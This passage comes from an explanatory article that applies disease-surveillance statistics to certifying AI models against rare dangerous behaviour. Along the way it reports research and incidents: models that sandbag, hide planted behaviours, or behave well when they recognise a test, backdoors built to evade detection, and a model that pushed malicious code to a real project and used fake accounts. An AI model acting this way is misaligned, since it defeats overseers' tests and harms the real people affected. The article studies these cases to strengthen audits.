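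The method of Li and colleagues, which bounds the chance of meeting a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, also uses bets. Early in testing, new kinds of failure keep turning up and would ruin any single bet, so the algorithm spreads its stake over many bets that start at different times. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. With perfect labels, the bound fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average. That helps a developer judge whether new kinds of failure are still common, but it is far above one in 10,000. Li and colleagues also prove that when the true probability is only just below the threshold, every valid procedure may need arbitrarily long to stop, so certifying a model that barely qualifies may take a very long time.

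### Choosing cases along the way

A tester who notices something odd in long tasks will naturally try more long tasks. The sample then no longer represents the deployment distribution, so the formulas above can't be applied to its failure rate without adjustment, even if that rate is zero.

If the tester knows how far the sample departs from real use, they can correct for it. Li and colleagues weight each failure by how often its task would occur in deployment, divided by how often the tester selects it. If the tester draws a class of tasks ten times too often, each failure in that class counts as a tenth of a failure. The guarantee still holds if the tester changes the mix of tasks after every run, provided that the ratios are known and none is too large. This works when testers draw from a fixed pool of logged tasks, but not when they invent a new prompt, because nobody knows how often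 users would have written it.

Zhou and colleagues drop the requirement of known ratios but give up any claim about the average rate. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use and on which the model scores below a set threshold. Their method tests two null hypotheses in parallel. The first is that the model has no failure mode. The second is that the auditor's strategy will converge on a failure mode within a given number of cases. The auditor can choose each case based on all earlier results, and the audit ends when the e-process for either hypothesis reaches 1/α.

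An audit can fail a model early, but it needs its full budget to have a useful chance of passing a sound one. An auditor who already knew the weak spot of an artificially degraded model needed only about 15 to 25 cases to expose it. But Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget is used up, no valid test can pass a sound model more often than its permitted error rate.

A pass also depends as much on the auditor's strategy as on the model. In the simulations, auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance often passed models that had a failure mode, because the plans were poor at finding it. A pass is evidence that the model has no failure modes only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any that exist.

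The experiments also involved common failures. The groups made up at least 5% of inputs. In the one real application, a language model extracted facts such as housing problems from 81 clinical notes, and its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The paper's headline claim, that as few as 20 cases can support rigorous conclusions, applies to weaknesses of that size.

### Several behaviours at once

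Developers usually worry about more than one behaviour. Suppose a developer tests for 20, each at 95% confidence, and issues a separate certificate for each clean result. If all 20 behaviours occur independently at a rate of exactly P\*, the chance of at least one false certificate is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive. It divides the permitted error by the number of behaviours, so each of the 20 is tested at 0.25% instead of 5%. The required sample rises only from about 3/P\* to about 6/P\*, or to about 7.6/P\* for 100 behaviours. The same runs can be used for every behaviour, as long as the grader checks each transcript for all of them.

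The other correction, due to Simes, is less strict. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the second smallest with 2α/m and so on, where m is the number of behaviours. In its basic form, however, it tests a single hypothesis, that all the behaviours are present, so a rejection shows only that at least one is absent.

A developer who wants a single certificate for the whole list needs no correction. If all 20 behaviours must come up clean, a model with even one of them at P\* has at most a 5% chance of passing, because the test for that behaviour alone has at most a 5% chance of coming up clean. The correction is for developers who want to certify the behaviours that came up clean even when others did not.

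The choice of null hypothesis also matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which deals with experiments on whether AI helps people do harm, warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and recommends publishing both corrected and uncorrected results. That is right for a test that presumes the model is harmless, because a stricter standard makes harm harder to demonstrate. Bonferroni is cautious only when the test presumes the behaviour is present, because it then makes the certificate harder to get.

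### Many contexts or many repeats

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because testers often run each context many times to avoid the effort of writing new ones. How much evidence the repeats add depends on how the behaviour is distributed across contexts.

Write c for the share of contexts that can trigger the behaviour and q for its probability on each run in those contexts. As before, the overall rate is p = c × q. If a tester draws n contexts and runs each one m times, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

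1 − {1 − c[1 − (1 − q)^m]}^n

The inner bracket is the chance that m runs expose the behaviour in a context that can trigger it. Veterinarians use the same calculation for herds, with c as the share of herds that are infected and q as the share of infected animals in each infected herd.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 runs and an overall rate of one in 10,000.

| How the behaviour is spread | 10,000 contexts, once each | 1,000 contexts, 10 times each | 100 contexts, 100 times each |
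|---|---|---|---|
| Always, in 1 context in 10,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 run in 10, in 1 context in 1,000 | 63% | 48% | 10% |
| 1 run in 100, in 1 context in 100 | 63% | 62% | 47% |
| 1 run in 10,000, in every context | 63% | 63% | 63% |

If the agent deletes its logs whenever the disk is full and never otherwise, 100 runs of a context with an empty disk provide no more evidence than one. If the deletion is random and equally likely in every context, a repeat provides as much evidence as a new context. For a fixed number of runs, using each context once is never worse than repeating contexts, and it gives the same 63% whichever row is true.

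Sometimes something other than the number of runs limits the tester. The EU's figures for Aujeszky's disease in pigs are 0.2% of herds and 20% of the pigs within them. At those rates, a tester with a perfect test can reach 95% sensitivity by sampling one pig from each of about 7,500 farms, or 14 pigs from each of about 1,570. The second plan needs almost three times as many blood samples but about a fifth of the visits.

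Agent testing can be similar. Suppose that building a realistic context costs 20 times as much as running it, and that the budget would pay for 10,000 runs if contexts were free. The tester can afford to run 476 contexts once each or 333 contexts ten times each. If the behaviour occurs on every run in one context in 10,000 and never in the others, the chances of finding it are 4.7% and 3.3% respectively. If it occurs on one run in 100 in one context in 100, the chances are 4.7% and 27%. A modest number of repeats therefore slightly reduces the chance of finding a behaviour that occurs on every run in a context, but greatly increases the chance of finding one that occurs only on some runs.

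Survey statisticians usually summarise clustering with the *design effect*, the factor by which it inflates the variance of an estimate:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how alike the results within one context are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different contexts) to 1 (always identical). Dividing the number of runs by DEFF gives the effective sample size. Kaur points out that benchmark prompts also come in families, built from a template or paraphrased from one another. Families of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 153.

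This is a rough guide, as Kaur says, because the design effect corrects a variance, not the probability of a clean result. For 3,000 runs in groups of ten, with a failure rate of one in 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the probability of a clean result would be 5% if the runs were independent. Using the effective sample size gives 21%. The beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends, lets the failure rate vary from group to group and gives 12%. Both methods show that a clean result is weaker evidence than it would be if the runs were independent, but using the effective sample size overstates the difference.

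A bigger difficulty is that a clean result gives no information about ρ. In the two-level model above, ρ is approximately q, the failure rate inside the contexts that can trigger the behaviour. When every run is clean, the tester can't tell from the data whether the behaviour could occur rarely in any context or would always occur in a few untested ones. The tester has to borrow a value of ρ from another behaviour or another model, or assume the worst and count contexts instead of runs. If the tester counts contexts, 10,000 clean runs in 100 contexts show only that the rate is below about 3%, rather than the 0.03% that counting runs would give. When developers publish only the total number of runs, readers can't tell which limit applies.

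### What repeated prompting has found

Broadwater ran a study of this kind that emphasised repeating each prompt. It used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH safety benchmark, on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered every prompt three times in the first round, to imitate ordinary benchmark practice, and up to 100 times in the second. An AI grader labelled the answers.

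In the first round of testing, Gemma and GPT-OSS scored almost the same, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the second, Gemma failed in 19.5% of its answers and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing misses large differences between models.

Repetition alone cannot explain these numbers. Both rounds used the same prompts and the same temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Asking more often makes an average more precise but does not bias it. The benchmark gives half marks to an answer that neither refuses nor does clear harm. Applying that scoring to the second round suggests that Gemma should have scored about 0.88 in the first round and GPT-OSS about 0.92. The gaps between these figures and the actual first-round scores are too large to be chance, so something else must have differed between the rounds, perhaps the grading.

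The gap between the two models also depends on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. If only harmful answers count, the failure rates were 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS, so Gemma failed about four times as often instead of two and a half times. If answers that did not clearly refuse also count, but gibberish does not, Gemma failed 11 times as often. A definition of failure written before the test would have settled which ratio to report.

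Other findings are better supported. For every model, fewer prompts had no failures after many answers than after three, as expected if some failures are intermittent. Failures also occurred at temperature zero, where people often assume that a model always gives the same answer. In a preliminary round with Gemma, the failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature zero and 7.6% at the highest setting, so testing only at zero would not have avoided the problem. For GPT-OSS, the rate in the main study fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose. Developers should therefore test at the settings users will have.

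Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That holds for failure rates of several percent. At a rate of one in 10,000, a prompt would give 50 clean answers 99.5% of the time, and the estimate would then settle at zero.

The same problem affects rules that save money by stopping early on each prompt. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calculates that running 200 tasks of 1,000 items five times each takes a million model calls. Its method stops repeating an item once the estimate for that item is precise or stable enough, which reportedly removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 items and ten repeats. The method is more cautious with weak models, where rare successes matter most. This is sensible for measuring average performance, but an item that keeps giving clean results looks stable whether its failure rate is zero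 or one in 10,000. A tester looking for rare dangerous behaviour should therefore use the saved trials to test new contexts.

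## How often the tests would miss the behaviour

The sample sizes above assume that the test catches every case. If it catches only a share Se of them, a run produces a flag only when the behaviour occurs and the test catches it. At the design prevalence, the probability of that is P\* × Se, which takes the place of P\* in the formula:

SSe = 1 − (1 − P\* × Se)^n

A tester who wants 95% surveillance sensitivity needs about 3/(P\* × Se) clean runs. The upper limit after a clean result rises from 3/n to 3/(n × Se).

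| Test sensitivity (Se) | Clean runs for 95% | The same at P\* = 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit after 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/P\* | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 3.3/P\* | 33,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 6/P\* | 60,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 15/P\* | 150,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 60/P\* | 600,000 | 1 in 500 |

A case is flagged only if the agent deletes its logs in the test environment as it would in real use, the record shows the deletion, and the grader recognises it. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, Se is their product, about 0.5, and the tester needs 6/P\* runs. A developer who checked only the grader would put Se at 0.7, stop after 4.3/P\* runs, and report a surveillance sensitivity of 95% when it was actually 88%.

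AI graders can be much worse than that. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation, the AI grader caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect. If a grader caught only a fifth of harmful answers, the limit of 0.57% that Kaur calculates from 520 clean prompts would rise to 2.9%.

Grading every transcript twice takes fewer resources than doubling the number of runs, but it helps only if the grader's misses are random. Two independent gradings would raise sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.75. If the grader always misses a log deletion that the agent describes as "freeing disk space", a second grading will miss it too.

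Kaur says that increasing detection sensitivity (Se) is the only way to test for a very rare behaviour on a fixed budget. With a fixed case definition, the gain is limited, because raising Se from 0.2 to its maximum of 1 reduces the testing needed by a factor of five. Larger gains require counting a more common event, such as any attempt to open the log file for writing, and then arguing that the dangerous behaviour can't occur without it.

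### False alarms and follow-up

The formula also assumes that the test never flags a clean run. Vets can make the equivalent assumption in disease surveys because they follow up every positive result. Meletis and colleagues warn, however, that it may be unreasonable if the disease is endemic or nobody does confirmatory tests.

The same policy works for a model if someone reads every flagged transcript. Rerunning the prompt is not a substitute, because a model that deleted its logs once may not do so on the next attempt, and the first deletion still counts.

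Reading the flagged runs takes a long time because false alarms grow with the number of runs, while true cases stay few. At a design prevalence of one in 100,000, a tester with a perfectly sensitive grader needs about 300,000 runs, which would contain three true cases on average if the model were exactly at the limit. A grader with 99% specificity would also flag 3,000 harmless runs. Reading these at five minutes each would take 250 hours. For ten million outputs, it would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

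Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests that Anthropic had believed were cut off from the internet. To look for further cases, Anthropic screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Reviewing those at one minute each would take a person about 77 working years, so Claude did the second review.

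That search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is only a weak positive control. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, the result would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%, and they were not a random sample, because they were the ones that earlier searches had been able to find. The first of those searches covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents because the method for selecting transcripts had overlooked a set with internet access, so the grader never received the relevant transcript.

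The follow-up review can also miss true cases. If the grader catches 90% of true cases and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, the sensitivity Se of the whole procedure is 0.81. A tired reviewer who has already dismissed 2,999 false alarms probably confirms fewer than 90%.

### Correcting the grader's count

When a behaviour is common enough for the grader to flag it regularly, the tester can correct the count instead of checking every flag. Epidemiologists have used the Rogan-Gladen estimator for this since 1978, and recent papers such as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommend it for AI graders. The derivation, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, is short. Flags come from true cases that the grader catches and from clean runs that it wrongly flags. If π is the true rate, the flagged share is

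p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (Se = 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (Sp = 0.968). If it flags 10% of a new set as similar, the corrected rate of similar pairs is 8.1%. If it flags less than 3.2%, which is below what false alarms alone should produce, the formula gives a negative rate that is then set to zero.

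A rare dangerous behaviour will nearly always be in that range. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. To separate a true rate of one in 10,000 from false alarms, a tester would need to know the false-alarm rate to within a few parts in 100,000, which would take far more labelled examples than anyone is likely to produce. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one catalogue of films from three labelled items, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate also becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small. This happens because the formula divides by that number.

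The correction cannot recover the true rate when the grader flags nothing, as happened on one of the datasets in *Catching One in Five*. The paper puts the true rate at 29% to 56% when a grader of this kind flags one case in ten, but only as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity by kind of defect and the formula needs sensitivity by turn of conversation. The tester should read every flag that turns up and, if there are none, use 3/(n × Se) as the upper limit on the true rate.

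A grader can also get the overall rate about right while missing many cases. The judge in the film and shopping study made eight false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so the estimated rate was only four percentage points too low. That may be good enough for comparing two shopping assistants, but for certification the false negatives matter on their own, because a false alarm elsewhere doesn't offset a missed log deletion.

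All these calculations assume that the grader makes errors at the same rate on the new material as on the labelled examples. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a tester can reuse one calibration for several models only under that assumption. The assumption is risky when a new model's writing is more persuasive than the old one's, or its explanations for its deletions are better.

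### Planting the behaviour to see who finds it

A tester can measure Se directly by including known cases of the behaviour in the test. For example, the tester could insert 20 transcripts of log deletion among thousands of clean ones, without telling the graders, and count how many they flag. If the graders catch all 20, Se is at least 86% with 95% confidence, and if they catch 18, it is at least 72%. The tester should use these lower limits in the formula rather than the observed 100% or 90%. There is then a 5% risk that Se is below its limit and a 5% risk that the clean result is luck, which can add up to 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the tester could allow 2.5% for each risk, which would require about 4.4/P\* runs if the graders caught all 20 transcripts.

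This tests the grader and the record, but because the tester supplied the behaviour, it doesn't test whether the test setting would bring it out. Testing all three together requires a model that has the behaviour, and researchers now build such models on purpose. They call them *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection, *AuditBench*, by training 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then trained the models not to admit to it, again using two methods. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.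 An audit counted as a hit if at least one guess described the planted behaviour. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had made the suspect model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

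If every audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of seven audits would find the behaviour 95% of the time. But 35.5% is an average, and success rates differed widely between behaviours. The basic investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, those counts were 37 and 41. Repeating the same audit would help little with a behaviour that the method hardly ever finds, and a positive control for one behaviour gives little information about sensitivity to another.

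These percentages also should not be used as Se in the formula at the start of this section. Se is the chance of catching a single instance of the behaviour, but the percentages measure the chance that a whole audit identifies a model's behaviour, at whatever rate that model shows it. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies. An audit that usually finds flattery may still have almost no chance of finding an act that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

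*AuditBench* measures how often an investigator finds something that is there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also tested for false alarms. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test, which can make a dangerous model look harmless. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, one team prepared two models that sandbagged and three benign models with odd habits. Another team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and readings from inside the models.

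The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three benign models. They were then given another 80 hours and allowed to train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. An audit that flags nearly every model can have high sensitivity and still be of little use. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate detection rates. Catching one of two sandbaggers is compatible with any sensitivity from about 1% to 99%.

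Auditors do worst when the behaviour appears only in narrow circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations where a user already held suitable extreme views, and almost never otherwise. Lamerton and Roger then tried five standard questioning techniques, taking 30 answers per model with each, and checked every flagged answer by hand.

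No technique found the models' loyalty to a politician when the auditor knew only that a loyalty might exist, or when the auditor was also told what kind of conversation would activate it. Each of these zero detection rates comes from only 30 answers, so the true rate in any one case could be almost 10%, but the result was the same for every technique and model size. When the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time on one of the three models. Petri's automated audits failed to set off the behaviour when the auditors did not know the politician.

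Some methods make the tests more sensitive. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a second "student" model on the suspect model's answers to everyday questions, then asked the student about hidden aims. Under the most direct questioning, the original *AuditBench* models confessed in 22% of answers on average and their students in 65%. The 65% figure is the best result from any stage of the student's training, so it assumes that a developer audits every stage.

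As a negative control, they also ran the procedure on a model with none of the 14 behaviours. Its student almost never confessed to 12 of them, but it appeared to confess to each of the other two, self-promotion and seeking emotional attachment, in up to 16.5% of answers. Without this control, an auditor might have taken such confessions as proof that a model had the behaviours. The gains were much smaller when the student was a smaller Llama model, and when the suspect model had gone through the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession.

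Another method, from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), uses a small amount of extra training on a fixed set of examples to reveal hidden behaviours. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers them. The method works in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

### Planted and natural behaviours

A detection rate for planted behaviours is useful only if natural ones are about as hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to think natural ones are harder to find. They planted each behaviour through narrow additional training, which earlier research had found to change a small and readable part of a model's internal workings, whereas a behaviour that emerges over months of general training may be more diffuse. Many of their models would also describe their behaviour when asked, until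 the researchers trained them not to. A model that developed a behaviour by accident during training may be unable to describe it.

The auditors in these studies also know that they are taking part in an exercise. The *AuditBench* investigator knows that there is a behaviour to find, and it gets ten guesses. A developer's staff have neither advantage when they audit a model they expect to release soon.

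Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, as a malicious developer might, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out its own plan to underperform might be easier to catch, because it could leave the plan in its notes, but it might also adapt to the auditors and become harder to catch.

There is no positive control for the most worrying case, a model that recognises an audit and chooses to behave. Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing model organism reliably evades audits this way. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a test of its own pre-release audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company. Such a test can establish that the audits catch an overt saboteur, which is a minimum requirement, but their sensitivity to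 a covert one remains unknown.

Until better controls exist, developers should treat sensitivity measured on planted behaviours as a rough guide and also calculate their certificates with lower values. If the conclusion holds at a sensitivity of 0.5 but not at 0.05, they should state this in the certificate.

### Models that recognise a test

So far we have treated Se as a property of the test, which is mostly true for animals, apart from differences such as the stage of infection. With a model, Se can also depend on how capable the model is and how it interprets the situation.

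In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) give a formula for the first kind of dependence. They rank dangers by severity, y, and let the detection rate, r(y), vary with y. If a model's true level is above a threshold, the chance that the tests find nothing above that threshold is exp(−A), where A is the area under r between the threshold and the true level. The chance of a miss is 5% when A is 3 and 61% when A is 0.5. If testers have few good tests for the most severe dangers, r is low where a miss would do the most harm.

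*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can be more damaging. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have ranked the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved since then.

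Recognising a test weakens the evidence only if it changes the model's behaviour. Let a be the probability that, in a context where the model would otherwise misbehave, it recognises the test and behaves well for that reason. Sensitivity then falls from Se to Se × (1 − a), and the number of clean runs needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a). If a is 1, every run is clean whatever the model does in real use, so clean runs provide no evidence of safety, however many there are.

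*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that Anthropic found no misbehaviour when it ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases, so a tester who saw only the first result could have wrongly certified the model.

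*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, on a task where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat. When the task included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. This corresponds to a ≈ 0.8 and a sample of 15/P\* even with a perfect grader. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. A sensitivity measured on Fable 5.1 would therefore have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

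Developers cannot estimate a from just the share of tests that a model recognises. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made. If that were equally likely in every context, sensitivity would fall by a little under half. But a scene that offers an easy chance to misbehave may look more like a test than a request to sort invoices does. The model might recognise 43% of all tests but 95% of those that offer such a chance, in which case the required sample would grow 20-fold instead of roughly doubling. According to cheema, Anthropic published little about how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

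A model's written remarks are also an incomplete guide to its suspicions, because it may suspect a test without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measured how often models mentioned testing without being asked. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 seldom expressed a firm belief that it was in a safety evaluation, and there was no clear pattern in which research tasks prompted such remarks. OpenAI has compared how often its models suspect a test on invented prompts and on real ones.

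### When the model thinks nothing is real

Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In the most serious case described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

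*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning assumed that nobody would get hurt. The incident supports them, since the people were real. A model that can reason its way into treating a real maintainer as fictional can do the same with a real customer. A tester certifying a model therefore cannot discard a positive result because the model's output expressed suspicion that the scenario was simulated. If testers excused failures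 on that basis but did not discount clean runs with just as much suspicion, nearly any model could pass.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in this scenario because of improved training or because they were better at recognising tests. Improved training would lower the rate of the behaviour in real use, while better test recognition would only make the test less sensitive. Clean runs alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both reduce the number of flags. If the models are recognising the test, the developer's other tests may all miss the behaviour for the same reason.

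### Secret triggers

A model may also misbehave only when its input contains a secret signal, such as a particular phrase. Security researchers call this a *backdoor*. Somebody has to plant it, for instance by tampering with the training data, so it has no close parallel in cattle.

Random testing is unlikely to find a narrow trigger. If the trigger is one particular string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a tester who tries a million of them at random has about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it. Lamerton and Roger's models had a broader trigger, and the auditors still failed to set it off.

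Choosing better prompts will not reveal some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that anyone who trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can plant a backdoor that outsiders cannot find by querying it. The proof relies on digital signatures, the cryptographic codes that show who sent a message. Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the tampered model differs from the clean one would be as hard as forging a signature, which is standardly assumed to be infeasible. The result does not show that anyone has put such a backdoor in a commercial chatbot.

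Because the tests would come out clean whether or not the model had a backdoor, a clean result doesn't change the probability that it has one. The result still puts an upper bound on how often ordinary users will trigger the behaviour by chance, which may be practically never. But someone with the key can choose an input that produces the behaviour whenever they like, so even a chance rate of one in a trillion offers no protection against them.

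Evidence about backdoors therefore has to come from sources other than the model's answers, such as controls on who can change the model and its training data, or inspection of that data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning random samples of training conversations were. It identified planted examples even when they were diluted with other data, although it became less precise as their share fell. Inspection requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor often lacks.

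### Looking inside the model

If a model can behave well because it recognises a test, testers can examine its internal activity instead of its behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 result is the best argument for doing so, because the written answers gave a rate of zero but intervening inside the model exposed a problem that the tests had missed. Comparing misbehaviour with and without the suppression also gives a direct estimate of a.

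The suppression was only partial, so the true effect could be larger than the estimated 8%. Interventions can also produce the effects they seem to reveal. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed their models' internal states towards honesty, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. A tester who suppresses awareness should try the same intervention on a model known to be sound.

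Internal tools have a mixed record of finding hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse. Sometimes they helped a great deal, as when a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words let the investigator detect a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 14 of 16 audits, compared with one of 16 for the basic investigator. A method that only generated varied prompts did at least as well, detecting it in 15 of 16.

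Taylor and colleagues had a similar experience with *probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also flagged benign models with oddities such as double negatives, so the auditors could not tell which results to trust. Internal tools need positive and negative controls just as graders do, and the same doubts apply to controls with planted behaviours.

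Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who can inspect every parameter, at least for certain simple kinds of model and under a further cryptographic assumption. The proof does not cover today's large language models, so it is no reason to stop inspecting them, but it rules out any general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor.

Developers will have to rely more on internal evidence as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has therefore moved from trying to explain models completely towards monitoring and investigating misbehaviour. The team is making progress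 on tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Lindsey judged in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Even an unreliable test of a model's internals can give the developer a reason to withhold the certificate, however many clean runs there are, if it shows that the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. A test that finds nothing deserves much less weight, because nobody yet knows how often these tools would miss a model that was hiding something.

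## Targeted testing and red teaming

Random runs are an inefficient way to look for a behaviour when the tester already has a good idea of where it would occur. If an agent is most likely to delete its logs during long tasks with access to passwords, a clean run on such a task is better evidence that it lacks the behaviour than a clean run on a request to sort invoices. Veterinarians also target their tests at the animals most likely to be infected. Meletis and colleagues call this *risk-based sampling* and explain that it makes surveillance more effective.

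The calculation starts from the *relative risk*, which Ausvet's *Risk-based surveillance*, a guide to an online calculator, defines as the risk in the high-risk group relative to the risk in the low-risk group. Suppose that 1% of contexts carry 25 times the risk of the rest. The tester can't just multiply P\* by 25 for the risky group and leave it unchanged for the rest, because P\* is the average over all contexts and the average would then be too high. The *adjusted risk* (AR) rescales the relative risks (RR) so that they average 1. With s for each group's share of the population, the formula in *Utility of surveillance data for planning for dengue elimination in Yogyakarta, Indonesia* is

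ARᵢ = RRᵢ / (RR₁ × s₁ + RR₂ × s₂ + …)

Here the average relative risk is 25 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99 = 1.24. The adjusted risks are therefore 25/1.24 = 20.2 for the risky group and 1/1.24 = 0.81 for the rest. At a design prevalence of one in 10,000, the behaviour would occur in about one run in 500 in the risky group and one in 12,400 elsewhere. One clean run in the risky group is worth about 20 random ones, so 1,485 of them give 95% surveillance sensitivity, compared with 29,956 random runs. If the tester samples both groups, the formula becomes

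SSe = 1 − (1 − P\* × AR₁ × Se)^n₁ × (1 − P\* × AR₂ × Se)^n₂

However, the risky 1% of contexts would produce only about 20% of all failures. The 1,485 runs include none of the contexts that would produce the other 80%, so any conclusion about those contexts depends on the assumed ratio of 25. WOAH requires anyone who tests only part of a population to justify extending the result to the rest.

### The Swiss cattle survey

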